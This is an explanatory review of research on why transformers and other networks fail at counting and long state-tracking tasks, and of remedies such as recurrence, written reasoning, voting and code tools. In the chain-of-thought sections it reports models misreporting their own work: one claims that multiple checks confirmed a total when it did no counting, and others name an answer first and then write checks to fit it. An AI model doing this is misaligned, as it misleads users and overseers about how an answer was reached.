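On some tasks, transformers trained on short inputs also work on longer ones. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a task they call counting. The prompt gives two numbers, and the network writes every number from the first to the second. For 2 and 5, it should write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then a stop marker. Networks trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers were nearly perfect at lengths of up to 150, the longest tested.

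This test requires reciting rather than totalling. Training also covered all the number words, because the two numbers came from the range 0 to 155 at every training length. A network could therefore pass the test and still be unable to say how many asterisks a row contains.

The training data had to include many lengths for the networks to handle longer sequences. Networks trained on a single length didn't extend to longer ones at all, although learning a single length takes far fewer examples than learning a mixture, as the sharing factor showed.

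The ability to copy a string in which every symbol is different also extended from 40 symbols to 50. Copying a string made of only two symbols failed completely at longer lengths. When all the symbols are different, the network can find the last one it wrote and copy the next, but with only two symbols it has to know its exact place, as in a row of asterisks. Zhou and colleagues also report about 0% accuracy for parity on longer inputs, which is odd for a question with two possible answers and suggests that the networks often gave no valid answer.

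### A conjecture about short programs

To explain the pattern, Zhou and colleagues use RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Each line of a RASP program corresponds to at most one layer, and the language has no loops. Their restricted version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that transformers can represent but rarely learn. Its variables are 8-bit whole numbers, with only 256 possible values. A program may compare positions or move to the next one, but not do arithmetic with them.

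They conjecture that a transformer is likely to extend to longer inputs under these conditions:

- A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
- The solution has a short RASP-L program.
- The training data is so varied that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

Reciting meets the conditions. Parity doesn't, because a program would have to add up the whole row and test a sum that keeps growing.

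Zhou and colleagues chose their tasks by hand. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Cheng instead used software to combine RASP-L operations and keep the shortest program for each behaviour, which produced 1,382 tasks on strings of zeros and ones. Cheng trained six-layer transformers on 137 of these tasks. The transformers were almost perfect at the training lengths but got almost no complete output right at longer ones. In 13% of cases, the transformer produced the right content but didn't stop in time.

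The thesis doesn't support the conjecture, but it isn't a clean refutation either. In Cheng's tasks the output is always as long as the input, so a network has to know the input's length to stop correctly, which is a form of totalling. One of the tasks was to name the most frequent symbol in a string:

| Required output | Right at 41–50 symbols (%) | Right at 91–100 symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The symbol once, as in Zhou and colleagues' version | 98 | 92 |
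| The symbol repeated once per input symbol | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the output cut to the right length | 93 | 90 |

Strings that use only two symbols are also the kind that Zhou and colleagues' networks couldn't copy. The conjecture is about programs that predict the next token, but the generated programs transform whole strings, as Cheng acknowledges. The thesis also gives conflicting accounts of the training lengths. Still, cutting the output to the right length fixed only a minority of the tasks, and Cheng found no explanation for the other failures.

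### A theorem for an idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner considers all transformers that have room for n tokens and are right on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one whose complexity score is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The score rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the precision of the numbers, the size of the parameters and the amount of attention between distant positions.

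The theorem concerns tasks that one fixed algorithm can solve at all lengths using only two kinds of positional information: a signal that repeats after a fixed number of places, and the distance between two tokens when that distance is below a fixed limit. For exactly these tasks, the complexity score stays bounded as n grows, and once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on every input of up to n tokens, twice the length it trained on.

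The proof works because a bounded score leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one gives a wrong answer at some length, and the learner drops it once the training inputs reach that length. For example, rows of 51 rule out min(n, 50). Once the training inputs are long enough, only correct algorithms remain.

The theorem doesn't specify how large n has to be. Real training doesn't cover every input up to n/2, and it doesn't minimise this score, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting parameters have a similar effect. Their experiments matched the theory's predictions of success and failure. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), all the tasks in these experiments lie in TC⁰, so fixed-depth transformers can represent them in principle, but they generalise to longer inputs on only some of them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With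 Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that transformers still tend to fail at longer lengths on tasks outside the theory's class.

Counting a row of asterisks does not fit the theorem's assumptions well. Subtracting the position of the first asterisk from that of the last relies on a distance that has no fixed limit. The theorem also assumes a fixed vocabulary, but if each number is a single token, longer rows need new tokens for their answers.

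### Totalling past the training range

RASP-L has a built-in function that returns how many earlier items equal a given one. Taken at face value, the conjecture therefore implies that a transformer trained to count on short inputs should also count correctly on longer ones, at least up to the largest number RASP-L allows. Chang and Bisk tested this with transformers of one, two and four layers, which had to output a running count of the items.

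They first added the plain list 1, 2, 3, ... to the training data to teach the networks which number follows 50. The networks learned to recite the list perfectly, but beyond the training range their accuracy at totalling items was 0% at both depths tested (two and four layers) and with every positional encoding. Learning that 51 follows 50 didn't enable them to work out that adding one item to a row of 50 makes 51.

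The task was easier when the networks also trained on a second symbol over the full range of lengths. Four-layer transformers then scored between 69% and 100% on rows of the first symbol longer than those they had trained on. The setup is like learning to count 100 bananas but only 50 apples, and then having to count 100 apples.

In a stricter version, each row begins with a number, and the network counts on from there. A row that starts with 70 has the answers 71, 72, 73 and so on. Training covers all the number words but no row of more than 50 items. Chang and Bisk also tested counting modulo 10 and selective counting, where a row mixes ten symbols and the network counts each separately. In selective counting, the test rows were longer than the training rows, but no symbol occurred more than ten times.

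The table gives the percentage right beyond the training range for transformers with four layers and an LSTM with one:

| Task | No encoding | Sine waves | Learned vectors | Rotary | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting on from a given number | 46.1 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Counting modulo 10 | 11.8 | 100 | 100 | 11.8 | 100 |
| Selective counting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.5 | 100 |
| Selective counting modulo 4 | 91.8 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 39.8 | 100 |

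No encoding works for every task. Shallower transformers mostly failed, with a few exceptions, such as a one-layer model with sine waves on counting modulo 10. These figures are upper limits, since each is the best result of five runs at the best point in training. The median run for sine waves on selective counting modulo 4 reached only 70.2%.

The successes depend on what each encoding makes easy. For counting modulo 10, a network only needs the last digits of the row's first and last positions. In the row at positions 37 to 86, these are 7 and 6, and 6 − 7 + 1 = 0 is the last digit of 50. All ten possible last digits occur in training, so a longer row contains no new ones. Rotary encodings change how attention compares tokens but not the vectors it averages, so in a row of identical items the average is always the same. Without a start marker, the rotary network couldn't learn even the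 training rows. In selective counting, the network has to ignore position, and Chang and Bisk suspect that rotary encodings make this harder because they favour recent tokens.

The rotary network scored 98.9% at counting on from a given number when the test rows were twice as long as the training rows, but it failed when they were four times as long. The 98.9% is the only result that looks like learning to reach totals beyond the training range. Chang and Bisk know of no general method that the network could be using, and they consider the problem of unseen totals unsolved.

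### Why a state can drift

The LSTM succeeded at all of these tasks because it was built to carry a state from one item to the next. Chang and Bisk also tried three newer recurrent designs, S4, Mamba and RWKV, which can be trained in parallel, as transformers can. None of them succeeded at every form of counting.

*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* offers an explanation. Many newer designs use affine updates, which multiply the state by a factor and add a constant, both of which depend only on the current item. Suppose a network tracks parity with one number, 0 for even and 1 for odd. Two ones in a row should leave the state as it was. Two affine updates together have the form

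h → A·h + B.

B must be 0 to keep a state of 0 at 0, and A must then be 1 to keep a state of 1 at 1. A state that has drifted to 0.1 therefore stays at 0.1. An update that depends on the state, such as rounding to the nearer of 0 and 1, would remove the error.

The paper proves the general version of this for any affine network that maps every state exactly to itself. Such a network may still work for a long time. If errors build up by 0.001 per step, the state reaches the halfway point between 0 and 1 after 500 steps.

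The researchers trained 13 recurrent designs on sequences of up to 60 items and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity, counting modulo 6 and rearranging three objects. The two designs with state-dependent updates stayed at least 90% accurate up to 1,000 items on all three tasks. None of the 11 affine designs did, and none stayed that accurate beyond 400 items on counting modulo 6. Mamba didn't stay that accurate beyond its training length on any task.

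### Four kinds of state tracking

A benchmark from November 2026 shows a more favourable picture of affine designs. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tasks by the algebra of their updates, using the example of variables in a program:

- In constant tasks, a variable keeps its first value.
- In overwrite tasks, it can receive a new value, as in x = 4.
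- In increment tasks, the new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5. Parity and counting modulo some number belong here.
- In swap tasks, variables exchange values.

Ordinary counting has no largest total, so it lies outside the hierarchy, which covers only tasks with a fixed number of states. Increments are the closest tasks within the hierarchy. Huang and colleagues developed a theory of which tasks transformers should be able to extend to longer inputs, and the paper shows that these don't even include all overwrite tasks.

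The researchers trained networks of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the constant and overwrite tasks at the training lengths but didn't fully generalize to longer sequences. Those without a positional encoding got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training range, while those with rotary encodings generalized to about ten times the training length. Transformers didn't fully learn the swap tasks even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design with affine updates, generalized perfectly to 64,000 updates on everything except swaps, where its better variant generalized to about ten times the training length.

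This seems to conflict with the study of error control, in which a one-layer Gated DeltaNet failed to learn counting modulo 6 and a two-layer one worked only up to 100. The networks in the two studies differ greatly in size and training. The theorem about drift also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and rounding isn't affine. The benchmark paper proves that rounding can let a design of this kind tell odd from even for inputs of any length, though it doesn't show that the trained networks work this way.

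### Transformers with feedback

Another approach keeps the transformer and gives it a state. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides eight layers into two groups. The lower layers process all tokens in parallel as usual. The upper layers process the tokens in order, and at each one they also receive their own final output from the previous token. The chain of computation therefore grows with the length of the text, while the number of layers per token stays at eight.

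They compared this design with an ordinary eight-layer transformer, using three training runs each. On parity, two versions trained on at most 40 bits were 100% right at 256 bits in every run, while the transformer stayed at 50%. On swaps of five objects, the networks trained on 32 operations and were tested on 256. The version with four layers in each group gave the right final order 97% of the time. The transformer did so 0.85% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the 120 possible orders. Without the feedback, the new design also fell to chance on both tasks. All the networks are small, with fewer than 30 million parameters.

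Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, studied a different kind of recurrence, in which the network runs the whole sequence through the same layers again and again. They used as many passes as there were swaps of five coloured balls. The networks trained on 2 to 10 swaps and saw only the final state. These are the percentages of fully correct answers at longer lengths:

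| Network | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, repeated | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| Four wider layers, repeated | 99.4 | 35.1 |
| Seven ordinary layers | 28.1 | 0 |
| Twelve wider ordinary layers | 38.1 | 0 |

Recurrence extended the range, but at 40 to 80 swaps even the best networks were close to chance. The results also depended on the input format. The figures above are for inputs with one token per swap and no positional encoding. Adding sine-wave positional encoding reduced the one-layer network's accuracy from 90.6% to 18.0%. When each swap was a short sentence of several tokens, the network either didn't learn the task or, with sine-wave positional encoding, got 0.3% right at 11 to 19 swaps. Ordinary text seldom presents each update as a single token, so accuracy on it would probably be lower than the single-token results suggest.

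### What recurrence costs

Recurrent networks have a clear advantage in counting because they update a state at each item, so they get one more step for each additional item. In Chang and Bisk's tests, a single-layer LSTM succeeded at counting tasks that transformers failed. Recurrence is slower, though, because each update has to wait for the result of the previous one.

Zhang and colleagues' design needs 4,000 layer computations in sequence to process 1,000 tokens through four recurrent layers, while an ordinary transformer needs four. This applies both to training and to reading a prompt. On ordinary processors, training steps ran more than four times as fast without feedback as with it. The difference would probably be larger on the highly parallel chips used for large models.

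Updating the state once every four tokens instead of at every token made training steps 2.27 times as fast. Accuracy stayed at 99% on 64-bit parity but fell from 100% to 20% on 64 swaps.

Affine designs don't have to wait for one update to finish before starting the next, because two affine updates combine into a single affine update. A computer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, just as it can add up twelve asterisks in four rounds. The same property keeps these designs from correcting a drifting state, at least in exact arithmetic. An LSTM's updates depend on its state, which lets it correct errors but prevents a computer from combining them this way.

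A recurrent design also doesn't guarantee that a language model will learn to track states from ordinary text. The November benchmark tested Merrill and colleagues' partly recurrent Olmo Hybrid and a transformer from the same family. Without special training, both got about 90% of the overwrite tasks right, but every open model in the comparison performed at chance on swaps at all lengths. Smaller hybrids trained directly on the benchmark's data did learn swaps at the lengths they were trained on.

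The researchers also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, all available by September 2026. The models did well on constant and overwrite tasks, but on increments and swaps they fell to chance accuracy at input lengths somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

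## Writing the steps down or handing them to a program

The newest models lose track of additions and swaps in long inputs, even though they can all explain both operations. Explaining a procedure takes only text, much of it familiar from training, whereas carrying it out means applying the rule to a particular input step by step without losing the state.

Dai and Fan found that nearly all the chains of thought that models wrote while counting stated the counting rule correctly, but the models did not always follow it. One model, whose capacity was 119, miscounted a row of 37 items. It wrote that multiple checks had confirmed a total of 36, but the text contained no counting.

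Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, collected small failures of this kind with a measure called the zero-error horizon. This is the largest size up to which a model gets every possible problem right. Sato tested GPT-5.2 without written steps:

| Task | Zero-error horizon | First failure | Right answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two numbers | 126 (larger number) | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
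| Parity of the ones in a string | 4 symbols | 11000 | even | odd |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 10 brackets | a string of 11 | no | yes |

The last question doesn't require tracking nesting depth, because an odd number of brackets can't balance. The product is exactly 100 too low, possibly because of a missed carry.

The horizon is a much stricter measure than counting capacity because a single mistake ends it. GPT-5.2 may still get most strings of five symbols right. The horizon also varies with the wording of the question, and ranged from 26 to 43 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model doing multiplication. Sato intends the measure as a warning for uses where one mistake is serious, and it works better for that than for ranking models.

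### What written steps add in theory

One forward pass has a fixed number of layers, but a model that writes out its steps gets another pass for every token. For example, the running parity of 1, 0, 1, 1 is 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means odd. To write the third state, the model looks up the second state in its own text and the third symbol in the question, then combines them. Each step needs two lookups and a table with four entries, however long the string is.

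A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't follow arbitrary rearrangements of five objects in a single pass for instruction sequences of every length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that it can if it writes down the arrangement after each instruction. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of written steps proportional to the input length is enough for any task with a fixed number of states, while a number that grows only with the logarithm of the length adds little.

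Given enough steps, a transformer can do anything a computer can. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey, cites a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine for T steps if it writes a number of tokens proportional to T. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The survey also describes a result from Feng and colleagues about problems that can be solved by building up a table of answers to smaller problems. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that in proofs about Turing machines, the generated tokens usually hold the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and the network carries out one step of the machine at a time.

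These proofs apply to real models only to a limited extent, for two reasons. They show that suitable parameters exist, but *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* warns that training may not find them. The proofs also assume the network has very good information about position. In some of the constructions in the survey, each token carries exact numbers such as its position i, 1/i and 1/i². A network that can read these can find the 38th asterisk in a row as easily as a name in a list.

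### Reasoning switched on and off

Dai and Fan tested 90 models with reasoning mode both on and off, which let them compare the same parameters with and without a chain of thought. They left out 13 models in which the switch made no real difference to the number of tokens used for reasoning. Across the other 77, the median change in counting capacity was zero, though the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

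The middle half of the models lay between losing three items and gaining seven, but a few changed a great deal. For 16 models the reasoning ran into the output limit of 8,192 tokens before wrong answers set the boundary, so Dai and Fan scanned these again with four times the limit. Here are five of them:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, higher limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 80 |
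| DeepSeek V3.1 | 15 | at least 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | at least 40 |

With the higher limit, the median change over all 77 models rose from zero to one item. Ten of the 16 still ran out of tokens or reached the end of the scan, so their true capacities with reasoning remain unknown. Eight models used up all 32,768 tokens on rows of 40 to 100 items, which they could have written out once in a few hundred tokens.

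Chain of thought helped most in models that could barely count without it. Dai and Fan conclude that it replaces the model's silent count with a different mechanism that has its own limit. The change helps a model that otherwise loses count at 12 but may hurt one that can already reach 83.

Reasoning does much more for tasks whose state can be named and found again. Dai and Fan gave three models a chain of words in which each points to the next, a list of numbers to add and subtract, and a machine with four states that changes state with every input word. They stopped at 320 steps. Two of the models went far beyond their counting capacities:

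| Task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Counting identical items | 89 | 115 |
| Following a chain of words | 299 | at least 320 |
| Keeping a running total | at least 320 | at least 320 |
| Following the four-state machine | at least 320 | at least 320 |

The third model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, provides no evidence for this because it can count 352 items and the tests ended before that number. But it lost its running total at 276 steps.

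Dai and Fan made a broader comparison using object tracking, testing 13 models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, 12 of them could follow more swaps, typically 4.6 times as many. Counting capacity in the same group rose by a factor of 1.07.

### Why "37 so far" doesn't help

A chain of thought can easily record the number 37. But like the note "7" at the start of the report, the number isn't tied to a place in the row, so the model can find item 38 only if it can read positions exactly.

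It helps to see what a person does differently. Suppose somebody counts a row of seven by copying it, numbering each letter in the copy and striking out the original. After three steps the page looks like this:

```
row:    /  /  /  a  a  a  a
copy:   1a 2a 3a
```

The strokes in the first line show where to go on, and the numbers in the second line keep the total. A language model can write the second line, but it can't make the strokes, because it can only add text at the end. What it has after three steps is this:

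```
row:    a  a  a  a  a  a  a
copy:   1a 2a 3a
```

The numbers still help. They keep the running total visible and make every item in the copy different, so the model can check that it hasn't skipped from 5 to 7. If the copy ends in the right place, its last number is the answer. But the letters are all the same, so to write "4a" the model only needs to determine whether there is a fourth letter, and the copy doesn't show this. Numbering the items thus turns counting into copying, and the hard part of copying a uniform row is stopping in the right place.

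A list of different names has no such weakness, because the end of the list is as easy to find as any other entry.

### How far models can copy

Dai and Fan tested copying separately. They gave two models a row of items and one tool, told them to call the tool with the row copied exactly, and compared the number of items in the call with the number in the prompt. The model with a counting capacity of 352 copied rows correctly up to 420 items. Beyond that it dropped whole blocks, so its copies were 50 to 200 items short. The model with a capacity of 89 copied rows correctly up to 448 items. Beyond that it repeated parts of the row, so its copies were too long.

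The second result is surprising, because a model that can copy 448 items ought to be able to count far beyond 89 by numbering the copy. Dai and Fan's collection of reasoning traces suggests that models often try something like this and get it wrong. They examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong count:

- In 247, the model counted its own copy or its own list of numbers, which didn't match the row. Of these, 125 stopped at a round number, 96 ran past the end, and 26 counted a copy that had changed along the way.
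- In 195, the model kept checking until its tokens ran out, or the number it had found never reached the final answer.
- In 151, the model really did count but made a slip. Most often it got the size of the last, incomplete group wrong.
- In 104, the answer had nothing to do with the written steps. Some models named a number first and then wrote checks that agreed with it.

One model listed numbers all the way to 1,000 before remarking that it still had to count the actual string.

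A plain copy may be easier because each item stays the same number of tokens from its original, so the network can look back the same distance at every step. Numbers and subtotals add tokens, so the distance to the matching item changes as the copy grows. Dai and Fan didn't test this explanation.

The written steps are also poor evidence of how a model reached its answer. In 434 of the 697 wrong traces, the final number didn't follow from the visible text. The same was true of some right answers. One model with a capacity of 132 gave up its tally of a row of 198 at 93, then wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct. It seems to have made an estimate without writing it down. However, some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, which may explain part of the mismatch.

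Writing out the steps can make counting worse. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) measured how many objects models can count in pictures. Gemini 3.7 Flash could count up to 150 objects when it answered directly, but only 80 when it wrote out its counting. The direct answers still used a median of 480 tokens of hidden reasoning, so the comparison is between hidden and visible steps.

### Small errors and sudden collapse

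Each written step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest model of this, every step succeeds with the same probability p, the errors are independent, and nothing repairs them later. The chance that n steps all succeed is then pⁿ:

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

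A language model that gets 999 steps in 1,000 right would complete a thousand-step task only about a third of the time. Its accuracy would decline gradually as tasks got longer, a prediction that can be tested against the measurements on counting.

Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 80% at 313 items to 20% at 345. If the model made independent errors at a constant rate, its accuracy over n items would follow a curve of the form pⁿ. A curve like that passing through 80% at 313 items would still be at 78% at 345, and wouldn't fall to 20% until about 2,260. The measured drop is much steeper, so something must make errors far more likely once a row passes a certain length.

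Steady slips may still account for the isolated errors models make on much shorter rows. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied such errors in small transformers. Each instruction in their task writes a 0 or a 1, ignores a symbol or, occasionally, reads back the last value written. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0", the correct reading is 0. The state is a single bit, and a two-layer transformer can represent a solution.

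Liu and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on strings in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore". It seemed to have learned the task perfectly when tested on new strings of the same kind. On strings with far more or far fewer "ignore" instructions, it made scattered errors, which they called attention glitches. The error rate varied between training runs and even within a single run. A one-layer LSTM trained on a twentieth of the data made no errors in any of 100 runs.

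The researchers suggest more than one cause for the errors. Attention spreads a little weight over every token, which in a long string dilutes the weight on the one instruction that matters. Concentrating the weight more sharply cut the errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them, and the researchers found that sharp attention can also concentrate on the wrong token. The networks were small and the work is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a transformer can pass every ordinary test of a simple procedure and still make rare mistakes in carrying it out.

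### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known experiment on execution is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

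Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles but began to fail at seven or eight disks. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the failures began at about the same size. The same thing happened in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of pieces change places.

The mistakes don't fit a constant error rate either. If each move had the same chance of going wrong, the first mistake would tend to come after the same number of moves however many disks the tower had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

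Lawsen replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, according to its acknowledgments, makes three main objections:

1. A move takes about ten tokens, so the answer for 13 disks takes about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that some of the models could write. Some models also cut their answers short and explained that the full list would be too long.
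2. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, no solution exists for six or more pairs of people in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had scored models as failing these.
3. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The list itself would have 32,767 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised the unsolvable puzzles.

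Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this, removing towers of more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But the answer for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first wrong move around move 40. Output limits don't explain that, as Lawsen more or less concedes by suggesting that the models chose to stop early, but choosing to stop doesn't explain an early wrong move either. The River Crossing failures also began with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

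Lawsen's third objection is the most useful one, although it rests on a few trials. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook example, so a model may simply have learned it. Either way, the models had the procedure in a form a computer can run, but they couldn't carry it out themselves for 255 moves. This agrees with the test in which the prompt supplied the procedure. These experiments mostly measured unreliable execution, rather than the lack of thinking that the title of Apple's paper suggests.

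### A million steps by voting

If each step is easy but long sequences cause errors, a program can split the sequence into separate model calls. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. For every move, it starts a fresh call that contains only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which the program passes to the next call.

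A program also corrects errors by voting. It repeats the call until one answer has k more votes than any other. If a single call is right with probability p, and the only competitor is one particular wrong answer, then the vote is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run. For p = 0.999 the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Errors per step | Chance of a perfect run |
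|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error about a thousandfold, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. They also discarded answers that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, because such answers were wrong more often. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

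The formula works only if errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random steps, and no step went wrong both times. But one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, which suggests a few positions are much harder than the rest.

In other puzzles this is a serious problem. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied one-step calls to Checkers Jumping. Most steps had almost no errors, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those steps more likely. With p = 0.4 and a lead of three, the formula gives a 23% chance of the right answer. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so they aren't simply difficult positions.

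Pushkin and Abbé had the models predict eight moves ahead instead of one and combined overlapping predictions, so a model could notice that a move led nowhere. With 12 pieces of each colour, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 56% of puzzles this way, compared with 16% with voting on single steps. So some context helps a model recover from mistakes, although too much context leads to mistakes.

Unlike a row of asterisks, both systems have a complete record of the state, given by the arrangement of the disks or checkers, and a program outside the model that stores it and tracks how far the procedure has got. The whole system completed the million steps, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 mini could follow the strategy for a million moves on its own.

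### Handing the row to a program

For counting, a model doesn't need voting if it can have a program do all the steps. Many current systems let a model write a piece of code, run it on a computer and add the result to the model's text. If the row is in a file, one line of Python is enough:

```
print(open("row.txt").read().count("*"))
```

The model writes the same line whether the file contains fifty asterisks or fifty million, and the count is exact. If the row is only in the conversation, the model may have to put it into the code:

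```
print("************".count("*"))
```

Now the model has to reproduce every asterisk. If it drops a block of 50 while copying, the program will correctly count a row that is 50 asterisks too short. In Dai and Fan's copying test this happened past 420 and 448 items, and the user could not have told from the result. They recommend tools that take a reference to the stored text, as the first line of code does, so the model never has to copy it.

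The model also has to call the tool. Sato points out that a model with a calculator may still do small multiplications itself and get them wrong, and that it can make mistakes when using the calculator's result.

Shojaee and colleagues did not allow tools in their puzzles because they could learn little about a model's own ability to follow steps from a program's answer. That restriction makes sense in an experiment, but a user who wants to know how many asterisks a file contains has no reason to accept it.

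### A computer inside the transformer

Percepta, an AI company, tried to remove the need for an outside program. According to its *Field Notes* (2026), it built a computer inside a transformer that runs C programs for millions of steps. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how it works. A compiler turns the C program into WebAssembly, a set of simple instructions such as "add the top two numbers". The transformer receives these instructions as tokens and writes out the result of each one, in at most five tokens, until the program ends.

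The parameters contain the rules for executing these instructions. Percepta generated the parameters with its own compiler instead of training them on examples. The network has only seven layers and an embedding dimension of 36. In one demonstration, it ran a Sudoku solver and solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes.

At each step the network has to find a particular earlier entry, for example the number most recently stored in memory cell 38. This is the exact lookup that a row of asterisks requires. Tzamos gives each cell j a pair of numbers, (2j, −j²), and looks up cell i with the pair (i, 1). The score is

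2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is highest when j = i. For i = 38, cell 38 scores 1,444, and cells 37 and 39 both score 1,443. The attention in this design takes the highest score and ignores the rest, so a difference of 1 is enough. In the 16-bit format that many language models use, both scores would round to 1,440, and the lookup would fail.

Pairs also make the lookup fast. Ordinary attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so every step of a long calculation takes longer than the last. With pairs, the earlier tokens can be treated as points on a flat surface, and a standard geometric method finds the highest score after checking only a few of them. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor.

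The design shows that a transformer can carry out exact procedures over very long runs, consistent with the theorems about written steps. It is not evidence that training would produce such parameters, and this network doesn't process ordinary language. Tzamos suggests using it as a fast component alongside a general model, and says that Percepta is still exploring how much a large model would lose if its attention had to work with pairs.
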